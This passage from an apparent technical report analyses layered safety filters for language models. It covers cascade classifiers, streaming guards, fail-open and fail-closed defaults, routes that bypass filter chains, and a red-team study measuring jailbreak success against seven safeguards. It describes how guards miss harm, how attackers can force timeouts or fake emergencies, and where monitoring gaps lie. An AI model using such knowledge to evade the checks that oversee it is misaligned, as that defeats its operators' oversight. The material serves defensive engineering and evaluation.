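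OpenAI uses much more compute to monitor for another risk, misaligned behaviour, in which the model itself does something it shouldn't. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring all of the model's externally deployed work with tools, at what OpenAI calls "significant compute cost". A topic filter would probably save little compute here, because an agent can exceed its instructions while doing almost any task.

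### Harmful prompts that a gate cleared

In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) describe a low-compute first stage that they built and then abandoned. A classifier scored each incoming prompt for risk. If it flagged a prompt, the system paraphrased it, wrapped it in markers, and instructed the model to treat the marked text as data. If it cleared a prompt, the model received it without this protection. This was meant to spare harmless requests the protection's side effects.

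Bayoumi and colleagues tested this gate on 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. The classifier cleared 116 of them as safe, a miss rate of 39%. Those 116 accounted for 73% of the attacks that succeeded. A cleared request was therefore about four times as likely to succeed as a flagged one.

The gate also gave up much of the benefit of the protection behind it. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded against two small open models:

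| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 21.7% |
| Paraphrase and markers, only on flagged prompts | 26.3% | 14.7% |
| Markers alone, on every prompt | 20.3% | 7.0% |

Using only one of the two protections on every prompt worked better than using both on just the prompts the classifier flagged. This may be partly because requests that look harmless to the classifier can also look harmless to the model, making it less likely to refuse them. The gate would therefore have withheld the extra protection from the requests that needed it most.

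This gate screened prompts, not responses, so its 39% miss rate is weak evidence of how often a first stage that screens responses would fail. Both kinds have the same problem, though, because later defences can't help with anything the first stage has cleared. Bayoumi and colleagues describe such a gate as "bounded by its false negative rate". They removed it and applied their defences to every request, accepting more refusals of harmless ones.

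Anthropic reduced the same risk by setting a low threshold for its first stage. But a low *m*₁ on known attacks doesn't guarantee a low *m*₁ on new ones, and *m*₁ is hard to measure from ordinary traffic. At the lowest threshold in the invented example, on a service with 100 harmful responses in a million, the classifier releases one harmful response among about 800,000 harmless ones. If the company sent a random sample of 10,000 released responses to the judge, the sample would have only about a 1% chance of including the harmful one. The share of traffic that a cascade escalates or refuses is easy to measure, but it doesn't show how many harmful responses the first stage has released.

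A developer therefore has to estimate *m*₁ from attacks that people or other models have designed to get past the first stage. Testing the later stage thoroughly can't replace this, because the later stage never checks a response that gets past the first.

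## What a stage can see, and when it must decide

A stage can judge only what it receives. "Yes, mix them in equal parts" is a harmless answer to a question about paint and a dangerous one to a question about bleach and an acid cleaner. A classifier that reads only the response can't distinguish the two cases at any threshold.

### Reading the response with its prompt

Anthropic's earlier safeguard had one classifier for prompts and another for responses. Some harm shows only when the prompt and response are read together, and a veto chain of two such classifiers can miss it because neither classifier receives both.

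Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which later became the basis of their cascade. The classifier first assesses the prompt alone, then reads the response together with the prompt, in batches as the model writes.

| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 in 695,000 queries | 2 in 226,000 queries |
| Jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions | 4, found after 27 hours on average | 1, found after 100 hours |
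| Real traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative compute | 100% | 150% |

The exchange classifier had slightly less than half as many vulnerabilities per query as the old system, and it refused fewer users. But the evidence on vulnerabilities is thin. If the exchange classifier had been as vulnerable as the old system, attackers would have had about a 21% chance of finding no more than two vulnerabilities in 226,000 independent attempts.

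Some of the improvement may come from a larger model rather than from the change in context. The exchange classifier was based on Claude Haiku 3.5, whereas the old response classifier was a small internal model. The two systems also guarded different versions of Claude, but Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

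### Context that misleads a guard

More context can also make verdicts worse. Many applications search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the user's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how such passages affect three versions of Llama Guard and two general OpenAI models prompted to act as guards. Each guard judged about 54,000 responses twice, once with the user's question alone and once with five Wikipedia passages added.

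On average, 8.4% of the verdicts changed, though none should have, because the passages were harmless and the responses were identical. When the guards judged harmful prompts instead of responses, 10.9% of the verdicts changed, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. She and colleagues checked 150 of the changes on responses by hand and found that 64% were also from right to wrong.

A single passage caused most of the changes in verdict, and using as many as ten made little difference. Randomly chosen passages also changed verdicts, though slightly less often for most of the guards that judged responses. On harmless prompts, about two thirds of the changes were corrections. The researchers suggest that harmless encyclopedia text makes guards more likely to answer "safe", which helps when a guard is too strict but also makes guards miss real harm.

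Two simple remedies had limited success. Letting the larger OpenAI model reason for longer reduced its rate of changed verdicts by only about 0.5 percentage points on prompts and 1.5 on responses. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents made all five change fewer verdicts on responses. On prompts, it helped only three, and for four of the five it increased the share of changes that were for the worse.

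A developer can avoid the problem by giving the guard the user's original question and the response, without the passages. Another stage then has to check the passages for hidden instructions.

A guard can also rely so heavily on the prompt that it largely ignores the response. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report from the company Astroware AI, describes a test of an early version of the company's guard on 332 prompts. Each prompt had one safe response and one that turned harmful partway through. The guard flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of the pairs, both responses in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe response, as a guard that read the responses badly sometimes would, so Lenin and colleagues concluded that it was deciding from the prompt.

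This is because about 98% of the harmful responses in the training data were harmful from the first word, so the guard could usually predict the label without reading further. Lenin and colleagues then trained a copy on pairs of safe and harmful responses to the same prompt, and averaged its weights with the original's. On six public test sets, the averaged guard raised 38% fewer false alarms.

### When every word shown is final

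Most chatbots display a response while the model is still writing it. Even in a veto chain, a decision to pass text is final once the user can see that text. The chain can stop the rest of the response, but it can't redact a phone number that the user has already read.

The guard therefore has to judge incomplete text. "People sometimes mix bleach with" could begin a warning or a recipe. *FreoStream* (2026) notes that a suspicious opening can turn out to be harmless, and that harmful intent may become evident only later. Lenin and colleagues describe two errors specific to streaming: stopping a response that would have stayed safe, and stopping one only after the user has seen the harmful part.

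Repeated checks also make a false block more likely. If a guard checks a response 16 times and each check has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, it stops 7.7% of harmless responses. This is the false-block formula for a veto chain, applied to one stage over time. In practice, the checks aren't independent because each one rereads most of the same text, so the total is usually lower than the formula gives.

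The program also has to check each piece of text before showing it. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, studies this for fixed text patterns, using a loop like this one:

```
text = ""
for each new chunk:
    text = text + chunk
    if check(text) finds a violation:
        withhold the chunk and stop
    show the chunk
```

If the program showed each chunk before checking it, it would detect the same violations, but only after the user had seen the chunk that completes the pattern. Even when the program checks first, it withholds only that chunk, and the user has already seen the earlier ones.

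An exact rule can also trigger too early. In one of Frost's examples, a rule blocks any text that contains both "color" and "shape" as words. If the first chunk is "color", it matches half the rule, but the match disappears if the next chunk begins with "s" and turns the word into "colors". If "color" later appears as a complete word and a chunk then ends in "shape", the program has to decide before the next chunk arrives, even though that chunk could turn "shape" into "shapes". Frost's program decides based on the text it has and withholds the chunk.

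### Learning from labels on whole conversations

To judge partial text well, a classifier needs to learn where harm begins, but most training data has only one label for each complete response or conversation. The simplest approach is to copy that label to every token. Wei, Yang and colleagues object in *ADTGuard* (2026) that this marks the harmless opening of a harmful response as unsafe. Suppose two conversations begin identically and only one turns harmful. Their shared opening is then labelled harmful in one and harmless in the other, so training pushes the classifier towards a 50% probability of harm for every token in it.

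Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on whole-conversation labels with two changes. First, they averaged its score *z* over the latest 16 tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average is about −1.4, which corresponds to a 20% probability of harm, while the high-scoring token alone would suggest a probability above 99.9%. Averaging prevents isolated spikes from stopping a response, but it delays detection. If the score jumps from −2 to 4 and stays there, the average doesn't rise above 0 until the sixth high-scoring token. In use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

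Their second change was to the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Instead of counting every position equally, they gave the most weight to the positions where the probe was most confident of harm:

loss = Σ *w*ₜ · *ℓ*ₜ, with *w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ)

Here *ℓ*ₜ is the ordinary loss at position *t*. It equals −ln *p*ₜ if the conversation is harmful and −ln(1 − *p*ₜ) if it is harmless, where *p*ₜ = σ(*z̄*ₜ) is the estimated probability of harm. An invented harmful conversation with only three positions shows the effect:

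| Position | Averaged score | Ordinary loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless opening | −4 | 4.02 | 0.03% |
| Ambiguous middle | 0 | 0.69 | 1.8% |
| Harmful instructions | 4 | 0.02 | 98.2% |

With equal weights, the opening would contribute 85% of the loss, and training would push the probe to classify it as harmful. The new weights reduce its share to about 4% of a much smaller total, so the probe can correctly classify it as harmless. If the conversation were harmless but produced the same scores, the confident mistake at the end would have an ordinary loss of 4.02 and 98.2% of the weight. This heavy penalty suits streaming, where one false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

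In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, each change reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both reduced it most. They counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even if some harmful text had already appeared, and they acknowledge that this may underestimate how many attacks succeed.

Other developers estimate where the harm starts. Lenin and colleagues labelled tokens before that point as safe and the rest as unsafe, and gave extra weight to tokens near the boundary. In their corrective data they generated the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the boundary was. Wei and colleagues instead used the detector's scores from the previous pass through the training data. Wherever the score had risen, the next pass raised the target for that token and those after it. This needs no labels for individual tokens, but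 it depends on the detector having already learned roughly where risk increases.

### Whole responses, sentences or single tokens

A company can hold back the full response until a guard has checked it, check and release it in batches, or check every token. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the delays using a guard that takes 36 milliseconds per check. It divides its average response of 160 tokens at punctuation marks into 16 "sentences" of about 10 tokens each.

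Checking the full response adds only 36 milliseconds, but the user sees nothing until the model has finished, which takes about two seconds at 80 tokens per second. If the model pauses for a check after every sentence, the first words appear after about 0.16 seconds, but the 16 checks add 576 milliseconds. SentGuard avoids most of this delay by checking one sentence while the model writes the next. It adds only 36 milliseconds at up to 160 tokens per second, because writing a sentence takes longer than checking one. At 320 tokens per second, the checks fall slightly behind the writing, and the delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues calculated these figures by simulating the timing of their test responses.

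A guard that checks every token has to be much faster. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measures Llama 3 at 9.8 milliseconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter model and 99.2 for the 70-billion-parameter model. If the guard is slower than the model and the program holds each token until the guard has checked it, text appears at the guard's speed. Lenin and colleagues report that their guard takes 0.37 milliseconds per token, but they get that figure by dividing one step of 23.7 milliseconds among 64 simultaneous conversations. Each user still waits the full 23.7 milliseconds, so the guard would keep up with the larger Llama model but not the smaller one.

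Ordinary guard models are inefficient at checking a response as it is generated because they have to reread the text so far at each check. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares a guard that reprocesses the accumulated text after every 32 tokens with one that reads each token once. For a response of 1,024 tokens, the first reads 16,896 tokens, about 16 times as many as the second. The second guard's computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the response.

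Ordinary guards can also be unreliable on partial text. Yu and colleagues tested guards on a set that includes the model's reasoning as well as its answers. WildGuard flagged 45% of the safe responses at some point, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 59%, though both did well on complete responses from the same set. SentGuard, which they trained on partial as well as complete responses, flagged about 5%. Training on the same kind of data gave it an advantage, but it also raised far fewer false alarms than WildGuard on four public test sets.

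### How late the verdict comes

Averaged over the five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful responses within the first two sentences. It also flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point. That rate would be far too high for most chatbots if it held in ordinary traffic, but ordinary traffic contains far fewer borderline cases than test sets do.

Yu and colleagues count sentences from the start of the response. Depending on where the harm begins, a flag in the second sentence may be late and a flag in the tenth may be on time. The count also depends heavily on the guard and the test. On WildGuardTest, a public set, SentGuard's first flag came after an average of 2.6 sentences, compared with 13.2 for the streaming version of Qwen3Guard.

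Harm that begins partway through a response is harder to catch. Lenin and colleagues measured how well their guard caught it in an earlier round of training. The version trained only on the corrective pairs had a recall of 72.6%, but averaging it with the original guard reduced this to 47.6%. They released an averaged model because it did better on the public test sets, so a guard can improve by the usual measures while becoming worse at stopping harm in time.

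They recommend that companies hold back a short stretch of text for the most severe risks. If a guard usually needs 40 tokens of harmful text before it flags a response, holding back the latest 40 tokens usually keeps that text off the screen. At 80 tokens per second, the user waits half a second longer for the first text, which then appears at its normal speed. If the guard needs more than 40 tokens, the user will still see the start of the harmful text.

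### Checks after the last change

With streaming, a stage must give a final verdict before the whole text exists. If a stage rewrites the text, the chain may send out a version that earlier stages never approved. The order of stages in a veto chain therefore starts to matter once one of them redacts, translates or otherwise edits the response.

Suppose the hardware shop's chatbot writes in English, a guard model checks the answer, and a translator turns it into Hindi. The chatbot writes "Never mix bleach with an acid cleaner", and the guard correctly approves it. The translator then leaves out "never", so the customer receives dangerous advice.

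In the earlier notation, *A* is the set of texts that the guard accepts. The guard has accepted the English text *x*, but the customer receives the translation *r*(*x*), which may not be in *A*. So each check has to run after the last change that could affect its verdict. For example, replacing a phone number with a fixed marker can't add a new phone number, so a check for phone numbers doesn't have to run again afterward.

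If its guard is weaker in Hindi than in English, the shop would be safer checking both texts than only the translation. The multilingual version of Lenin and colleagues' guard, for example, missed 4.6% of harmful responses in English but 22.2% in Hindi. With a guard like that, the English check catches most of the harmful text the model writes, and the Hindi check can catch mistakes the translator introduces. Running both takes more computation and causes more false blocks.

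Cloudera's *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence* follows this rule for text answers. After the model responds, the software masks or unmasks personal data, runs the customer's own post-processing, and then passes the answer to the final judge. Unmasking replaces markers with the real data, so a judge that ran before it would not check the data the user receives.

The final check must also come after the last change but before anything that is hard to undo, such as storing the text, displaying it or acting on it. Netresearch moved its checks ahead of storage because of the leaked password.

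Netresearch's move also means that a retry now produces a new response, whereas before it could return the stored copy of the old one. But stored responses no longer pass through the checks when the software reuses them, so a new rule wouldn't apply to answers stored before it was added. The checks also don't cover streamed responses, which take a different route through the software.

Order also matters when someone can override a verdict. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi et al., 2026) simulates a nuclear power plant's control room in which five AI agents act as the operators. Up to ten optional layers, run in a fixed order, can allow, modify or block the agents' messages and actions. The first layer verifies where an incoming message came from. Later, a language model acting as safety advisor can veto an action, but in one mode the senior operator can override the veto by giving a reason.

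A hard-coded lock on forbidden actions, such as silencing certain alarms, comes after the advisor, so it checks the action that remains after any changes and overrides. Lee and colleagues chose this order so that overriding a veto can't authorise a forbidden action.

Rewriting also limits how quickly a chain can show streamed text. A redactor can't recognise a phone number from its first three digits, and a translator may need the end of a sentence before it can translate the beginning. The chain has to hold the text until these stages have finished with it and the final check has run, even if the guard could judge every token instantly.

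## Stages that fail, time out or are skipped

A stage can also fail to return a usable verdict. The server running a guard model may crash or respond too slowly, and a judge may give an answer the program can't parse. When Yang had Claude Sonnet judge 100 agent actions one at a time, two calls failed twice because the model copied an example identifier from its instructions.

The chain then has to handle the response without knowing what the stage would have decided. A stage fails open if the chain treats the missing verdict as an acceptance, and fails closed if the chain treats it as a rejection. A programmer can settle this by accident. Suppose a judge should answer either "safe" or "unsafe". These two tests agree on both answers:

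```
accepted = (answer != "unsafe")     # fails open
accepted = (answer == "safe")       # fails closed
```

If the judge replies "I can't help with that", or sends nothing before the timeout, the first test accepts the response and the second rejects it.

A forwarding bug can also either block content or let it through. If a web filter's programmer forgot the call to the next element, the filter blocks the request. But if a central loop runs the stages and stops only when one returns "block", it treats a stage that returns nothing as if that stage had found no harm.

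### Fail-safe defaults and complete mediation

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that a system should refuse access unless it has a reason to grant it, a principle they called fail-safe defaults. They reasoned that a mistake in a rule for granting access usually locks out someone entitled to it, who complains, whereas a mistake in a rule for refusing access lets in someone who shouldn't be there, and nobody may notice. Similarly, users are unlikely to report a filter that has failed open, because they still get their answers.

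The principle also applies to the default at the end of the chain. A chain that releases any response no stage has blocked will also release responses that its stages failed to check. If every stage must explicitly accept a response before its release, the chain will block those responses. The two designs make identical decisions when every stage works, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They were also wary of saving the result of a check for later, since permissions may change in the meantime. Netresearch's software has this weakness because it skips the checks when it reuses stored responses.

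### What outages cost

Suppose a stage gives no usable verdict on a fraction *u* of responses. If it fails open, it misses all the harmful responses in that fraction and its usual share *m* of the others. If it fails closed, the same reasoning applies to its false-block rate *f*:

failing open: miss rate = *u* + (1 − *u*)*m* = *m* + *u*(1 − *m*)

failing closed: false-block rate = *f* + *u*(1 − *f*)

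If a judge misses 10% of harmful responses when running and is down 0.1% of the time (almost nine hours a year), failing open raises its overall miss rate to 10.09%. Outages matter more for better stages. The same downtime would almost double the miss rate of a judge that missed only 0.1%.

Suppose a veto chain has three stages, each down 0.1% of the time, and their outages are independent. If the stages fail closed, the chain stops about 3,000 responses in a million (1 − 0.999³) because at least one stage is down, which is six times the share of exchanges that Anthropic's production cascade flagged for refusal. If the stages fail open, the other two usually still check the response when one is down. For the judge, guard model and keyword filter in the earlier example, the chain's miss rate would rise only from 0.80% to 0.81%, assuming their errors are also independent.

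Outages at different stages are often correlated, because the stages may share a cloud provider, a network connection or a gateway, the program that passes a company's requests to its models. If every stage goes down together and fails open, the chain releases every output unchecked, however many stages it has.

| Each stage down 0.1% of the time | Independent outages | One shared outage |
|---|---|---|
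| Failing open: the chain's miss rate | 0.81% | 0.90% |
| Failing closed: responses stopped per million | about 3,000 | 1,000 |

The 0.90% is an average over the year. During the shared outage the miss rate is 100%, and adding more stages with the same weak point cannot bring the average below 0.1%.

A company could avoid most of both problems by letting one stage fail open but blocking the response if two or more return no verdict. If outages were independent, this rule would block only about 3 responses in a million, while a shared outage would still block every response. The rule works for stages that look for the same harm. If only one stage looks for personal data, the system should block the response whenever that stage fails.

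With a single filter, whether to fail open or closed depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. If 100 responses in a million are harmful, failing closed during an outage blocks about 10,000 harmless responses for every harmful one. Failing closed is then worthwhile only if releasing a harmful response is more than about 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. But if attackers notice the outage and 1% of responses become harmful, that threshold falls to about 100 times.

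Harmful content can also cause missing verdicts. When Yang had Claude Haiku judge risky commands from RedCode, a platform filter blocked all its answers for four batches, or 40 of the 598 commands. A judge that failed open would have let all 40 through. In the formula for failing open, *u* therefore has to be the share of *harmful* responses without a verdict, which can be much higher than the share of time a server is down. If 40 in 598 harmful responses get no verdict, a judge that misses 10% of the rest would miss 16% overall. An attacker might also cause such failures deliberately, for instance with a text long enough to make the check time out.

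If the first stage of a cascade fails, the chain can send everything to the second stage instead of releasing or blocking it. This shouldn't add misses, but it may overload the second stage. In Anthropic's production version, which normally escalates about 5.5% of exchanges, the second stage would receive about 18 times its usual load and might time out as well.

### Default settings in current products

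The content filter for Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, fails open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering. The reply has the status code for success and an ordinary finish reason such as "length", but the `content_filter_results` field contains an error message. Microsoft recommends checking for this error, and an application can still fail closed by withholding the text when it finds one.

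*Content filtering*, an older Microsoft page about the same service, describes the same behaviour but calls the field `content_filter_result`, without the final "s". A program that looks for only one spelling could miss the warning.

Products that let users add filters to different models often block by default when a filter fails. API7's *Guardrail Behavior* covers AISIX, a gateway that can screen prompts and responses. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* and *Vigil Guard* describe two outside filters that the LiteLLM gateway can call. The monitoring company Fiddler offers a third, and Mend's *Error handling* covers a programming library.

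| Product | Default when a check can't run |
|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | release |
| AISIX | block |
| Prisma AIRS through LiteLLM | block |
| Vigil Guard through LiteLLM | block |
| Fiddler through LiteLLM | block if the service is unreachable, release if one of its internal checks doesn't finish |
| Mend | release |

Mend's default lets the request continue. Mend calls this "fail-safe", but Saltzer and Schroeder used the term to mean the opposite. The library marks the result as a failed execution, so an application can still react to it.

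One setting can also cover very different failures. In NeuralTrust's filter, `fail_open: true` applies to every unsuccessful reply, including those for rejected credentials or too many requests. A crashed server usually comes back, but an expired key could disable the filter until someone noticed. The Prisma AIRS integration always blocks on configuration errors, even if the company has chosen to release outputs during outages. Its default timeout is 10 seconds. A shorter timeout would reduce the wait for users but leave more slow checks without a verdict.

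An upgrade can change how a filter fails. Before version 0.11.0, AISIX failed open unless the configuration file specified otherwise. It now fails closed by default. API7's keyword and personal-data filters used to ignore the `fail_open` setting, so someone may have left it on without any effect. If so, those filters start letting through content that the gateway can't read after the upgrade. Fiddler warns that LiteLLM versions before 1.91.0 accept its `fail_on_error` setting but silently ignore it.

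A backup filter can reduce the number of missing verdicts. LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder*, in a preview build of the documentation, gives each filter separate settings for a pass, a failure and an error:

```
primary scanner:   pass -> allow    fail -> block    error -> next
backup scanner:    pass -> allow    fail -> block    error -> allow
```

If a scanner and its backup are each down 0.1% of the time and their outages are independent, both are down for one request in a million. Changing the end-of-chain default from "allow" to "block" would stop only those requests, so a company with a good backup has little reason to fail open. LiteLLM also suggests listing the same filter twice to retry after a timeout, but this helps only if the fault is brief. If the second attempt also runs after a rejection, a filter whose verdicts vary may accept harmful text that it rejected the first time.

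Operators also need to distinguish outages from rejections. MuleSoft's *A2A v1 Azure Content Guardrails Policy*, which screens messages between agents, returns status 403 if the content breaks the rules, and 503 if the check itself fails and the company has disabled failing open. Without this distinction, an outage could look like a sudden rise in harmful messages. It could also inflate the measured false-block rate and lead a developer to loosen a classifier that was working properly.

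### Routes around the chain

Complete mediation fails if a response can reach the user without entering the chain. AISIX, for example, doesn't screen files that users upload or download, whatever filters the company has set up. The usage records don't show that the files went unscreened, because the fields for filter results are empty.

The gateway runs a filter only where someone has attached it, for example to a model or a team. If a company attaches a filter to one model and then adds that model to a group, the filter doesn't check requests addressed to the group, even when the gateway passes them to that model. Deleting a model or team removes its attachments, and a filter that loses its last attachment stops running.

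If a share *r* of harmful responses bypasses the chain, the overall miss rate is *m* + *r*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the chain's own miss rate. The same formula applies when the chain fails open, but setting the stages to fail closed doesn't help with a bypass because none of them runs. An attacker who finds a way around the chain can use it every time, which makes *r* 100% for that attacker.

AISIX logs a reason when a filter fails open, but it doesn't log every unchecked response. The gateway normally blocks a streamed response that exceeds the buffer limit, 256 kibibytes by default. If a company chooses to release such responses instead, the gateway sends the unchecked text without recording a bypass.

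### Emergency exceptions

Blocking output when a filter fails is usually safe for a chatbot, but it could leave a robot arm pressing on someone. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a gate that fails closed, with a few exceptions. A language model proposes the robot's actions, and the gate compares each one with a mission that the operator has digitally signed. A second gate checks physical safety, and the robot acts only if both accept.

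The first gate rejects an action if the signature is invalid, a field is missing or its own software raises an error, but a separate policy can authorise a few emergency actions in advance: stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. Chepuri and Srivastava also warn that the robot must never carry out the model's raw proposal just because the gate has crashed.

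In 240 attack trials, the models proposed 109 unauthorised actions, and the gate rejected all of them. These trials did not include an outage, so they don't show how well the failure policy works.

Attackers can also exploit exceptions by faking an emergency. In one early test, the gate accepted an unauthorised return to base because the mission policy did not require the battery to be low. Adding that requirement fixed the problem. The same omission could be worse in an emergency policy than in an ordinary rule like this one, because an emergency policy has to work when the normal checks are down.

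A chatbot could have a similar exception for a few prewritten messages, such as one that gives the number for the emergency services. People can check these messages in advance, so the chatbot could send them even if every stage were down.

### Verdicts from a substituted model

Failing open or closed doesn't help when the wrong model returns a valid verdict. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges, but the service used Opus 4.8 for 50 of the 112 batches. Twelve of these substitutions followed a refusal, and in two more the transcript showed a version change without a refusal. The remaining 36 appeared only in a log field that recorded which model answered each call.

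The substitutions were also uneven. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions from areas the rules were not written for, but only 32% of those in the collection developers used to tune the rules. Yang draws no conclusion about the cause. The rules and the judge still overlapped little with either version, but a chain's measured miss rate may not hold if a different model handles much of the difficult traffic.

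A company could compare the requested and actual versions on every call and treat a mismatch as a missing verdict. In Yang's collection, failing closed on every mismatch would have blocked 45% of the batches. A more practical rule would be to accept any version the company has tested in that position and treat all others as missing verdicts.

A judge's error rates can vary even when its version stays the same. Sonnet 4.6 raised false alarms on 6 of 379 harmless actions in one collection and on 76 in another, where Yang had changed the instructions and how the tasks were sent. A company therefore has to keep these fixed too, or retest the judge when they change.

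## Testing the whole chain

A company can measure the miss rate of every stage and still not know the miss rate of its chain, because the individual rates allow a wide range of results. The correlation formula narrows that range only if all the stages judge the same text. In practice, an attacker can write different text for different stages, and some stages change the text before the next one checks it.

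Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that are easy to confuse, and measured all of them on one chain:

| Quantity | How to measure it | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weak requests | Attack each stage separately and compare which harmful requests succeed | Can an attacker get the same harmful content past each stage, using a different prompt each time? |
| Misses on the same prompt | Run one set of prompts past every stage | Does one stage catch what another misses? |
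| The assembled chain's miss rate | Attack the whole chain | How often does harmful content reach the user? |

Suppose someone wants the toxic-gas instructions from the hardware shop's chatbot. One wording of the request gets past the guard model but not the judge, and another gets past the judge but not the guard model. Both stages have a weakness on this request, but neither wording gets through the whole chain. The chain fails only if the attacker finds another wording that gets past both stages, and testing each stage separately can't show whether that would happen.

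The correlation formula applies to misses on the same prompt. It gives the wrong answer if used with a correlation between shared weak requests, unless every prompt that gets past one stage also gets past the other, which is unlikely.

### Seven safeguards, one at a time

Alotaibi and Ahmed protected two open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, with seven safeguards:

- a filter that blocks text the model finds improbable
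- a simple statistic that flags unusual tokens
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters
- two probes, one on a middle layer of the protected model and one on an early layer
- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- a vote over the answers to several scrambled copies of the prompt

An automated search tried to get harmful answers to 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. It ran three times each against the bare model, every individual safeguard and the full chain, and it adapted its prompts to whatever safeguard was in place. Most of the results below are for Vicuna. The researchers chose it as the main target because it is easy to attack, and they could only measure whether safeguards fail together if each one sometimes failed.

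A separate model graded the responses but refused to grade 240 of the 8,003. A second grader classified 167 of those 240 as harmful. Counting all 240 as safe would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each safeguard.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then repeated the test with a second kind of automated attack. These are the shares of attempts on Vicuna that succeeded:

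| Safeguard | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% |
| Unusual-token statistic | 74% | 24% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% |
| Improbable-text filter | 72% | 24% |
| Vote over scrambled copies | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The guard model was the only safeguard that helped much against the first attack, which got past it 3% of the time. The second attack got past it 19% of the time, despite trying about a thirtieth as many prompts per request. That is barely below the 22% for the model with no safeguard. The refusal prompt did nothing against the first attack but had the lowest miss rate against the second, though a longer search might have raised it. A miss rate therefore depends on both the stage and the attack, and a company that quotes the 3% alone would badly overstate what its guard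 model can do.

### Agreement between stages needs a baseline

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared which of the 100 requests succeeded against each safeguard under the first attack. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that don't include the guard model, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which could mean that these safeguards share blind spots.

Some requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the safeguards. Suppose attacks on a model always succeed for 70 of 100 requests and always fail for the other 30. Two attack runs would then succeed on exactly the same requests, a correlation of 1, even with no safeguards installed. Varying difficulty causes correlation here just as it does in Eckhardt and Lee's model of redundant programs.

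The researchers estimated how much agreement to expect without safeguards by comparing their three runs against the undefended model with one another. The correlations between runs were 0.56, 0.64 and 0.66, with an average of 0.62. Five of the 15 pairs of safeguards exceeded that average, but by at most 0.026, which is much less than the spread among the three correlations between runs. So there is no evidence that any two of these safeguards share more weak requests than the model and the test set would produce without them.

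After the researchers accounted for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average correlation for the 15 pairs of safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.17. Most of the safeguards' agreement therefore probably comes from the requests, though this doesn't make the safeguards independent.

The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations between 0.01 and 0.11. These low values are only weak evidence that the guard model complements the others well, because the first attack got past it on only about 3 requests in 100, which left few misses to correlate.

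Estimating the baseline takes several runs. No pair exceeded it after two runs, but five did after the third. On Llama-2, the three correlations were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17, too scattered to use for comparison, because the attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests.

### Stages that change nothing

To measure misses on the same prompt, Alotaibi and Ahmed took the final prompts from eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against the bare model. They ran all 800 prompts past every safeguard on Vicuna:

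| Safeguard | Prompts blocked, out of 800 | Prompts that drew a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.5% |
| Improbable-text filter | 0 | 73.5% |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 73.5% |
| Unusual-token statistic | 7 | 72.8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 71.1% |
| Refusal prompt | 0 | 71.3% |
| Vote over scrambled copies | 0 | 57.0% |
| Guard model | 786 | 1.4% |

The filter, the statistic and both probes blocked few prompts or none, and the user would have received the model's own answer to the rest. The refusal prompt and the vote don't block prompts, but they changed nearly every answer.

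Neither the improbable-text filter nor the early-layer probe blocked any prompts from this attack, so both reproduced the unprotected model's results. Their correlation was therefore exactly 1, which would normally mean that they share every blind spot. A developer can discover that neither blocked anything only by running the unprotected model on the same prompts. The improbable-text filter can still be useful, since it blocked every prompt from another attack in the study.

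A stage can also block many prompts while adding little protection. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but the model would have refused nearly all of those anyway. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem of deciding which refusals to credit to a guard. The guard's share of a protected system's refusals ranged from none to nearly all, depending on how they set up the test.

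### What got past the assembled chain

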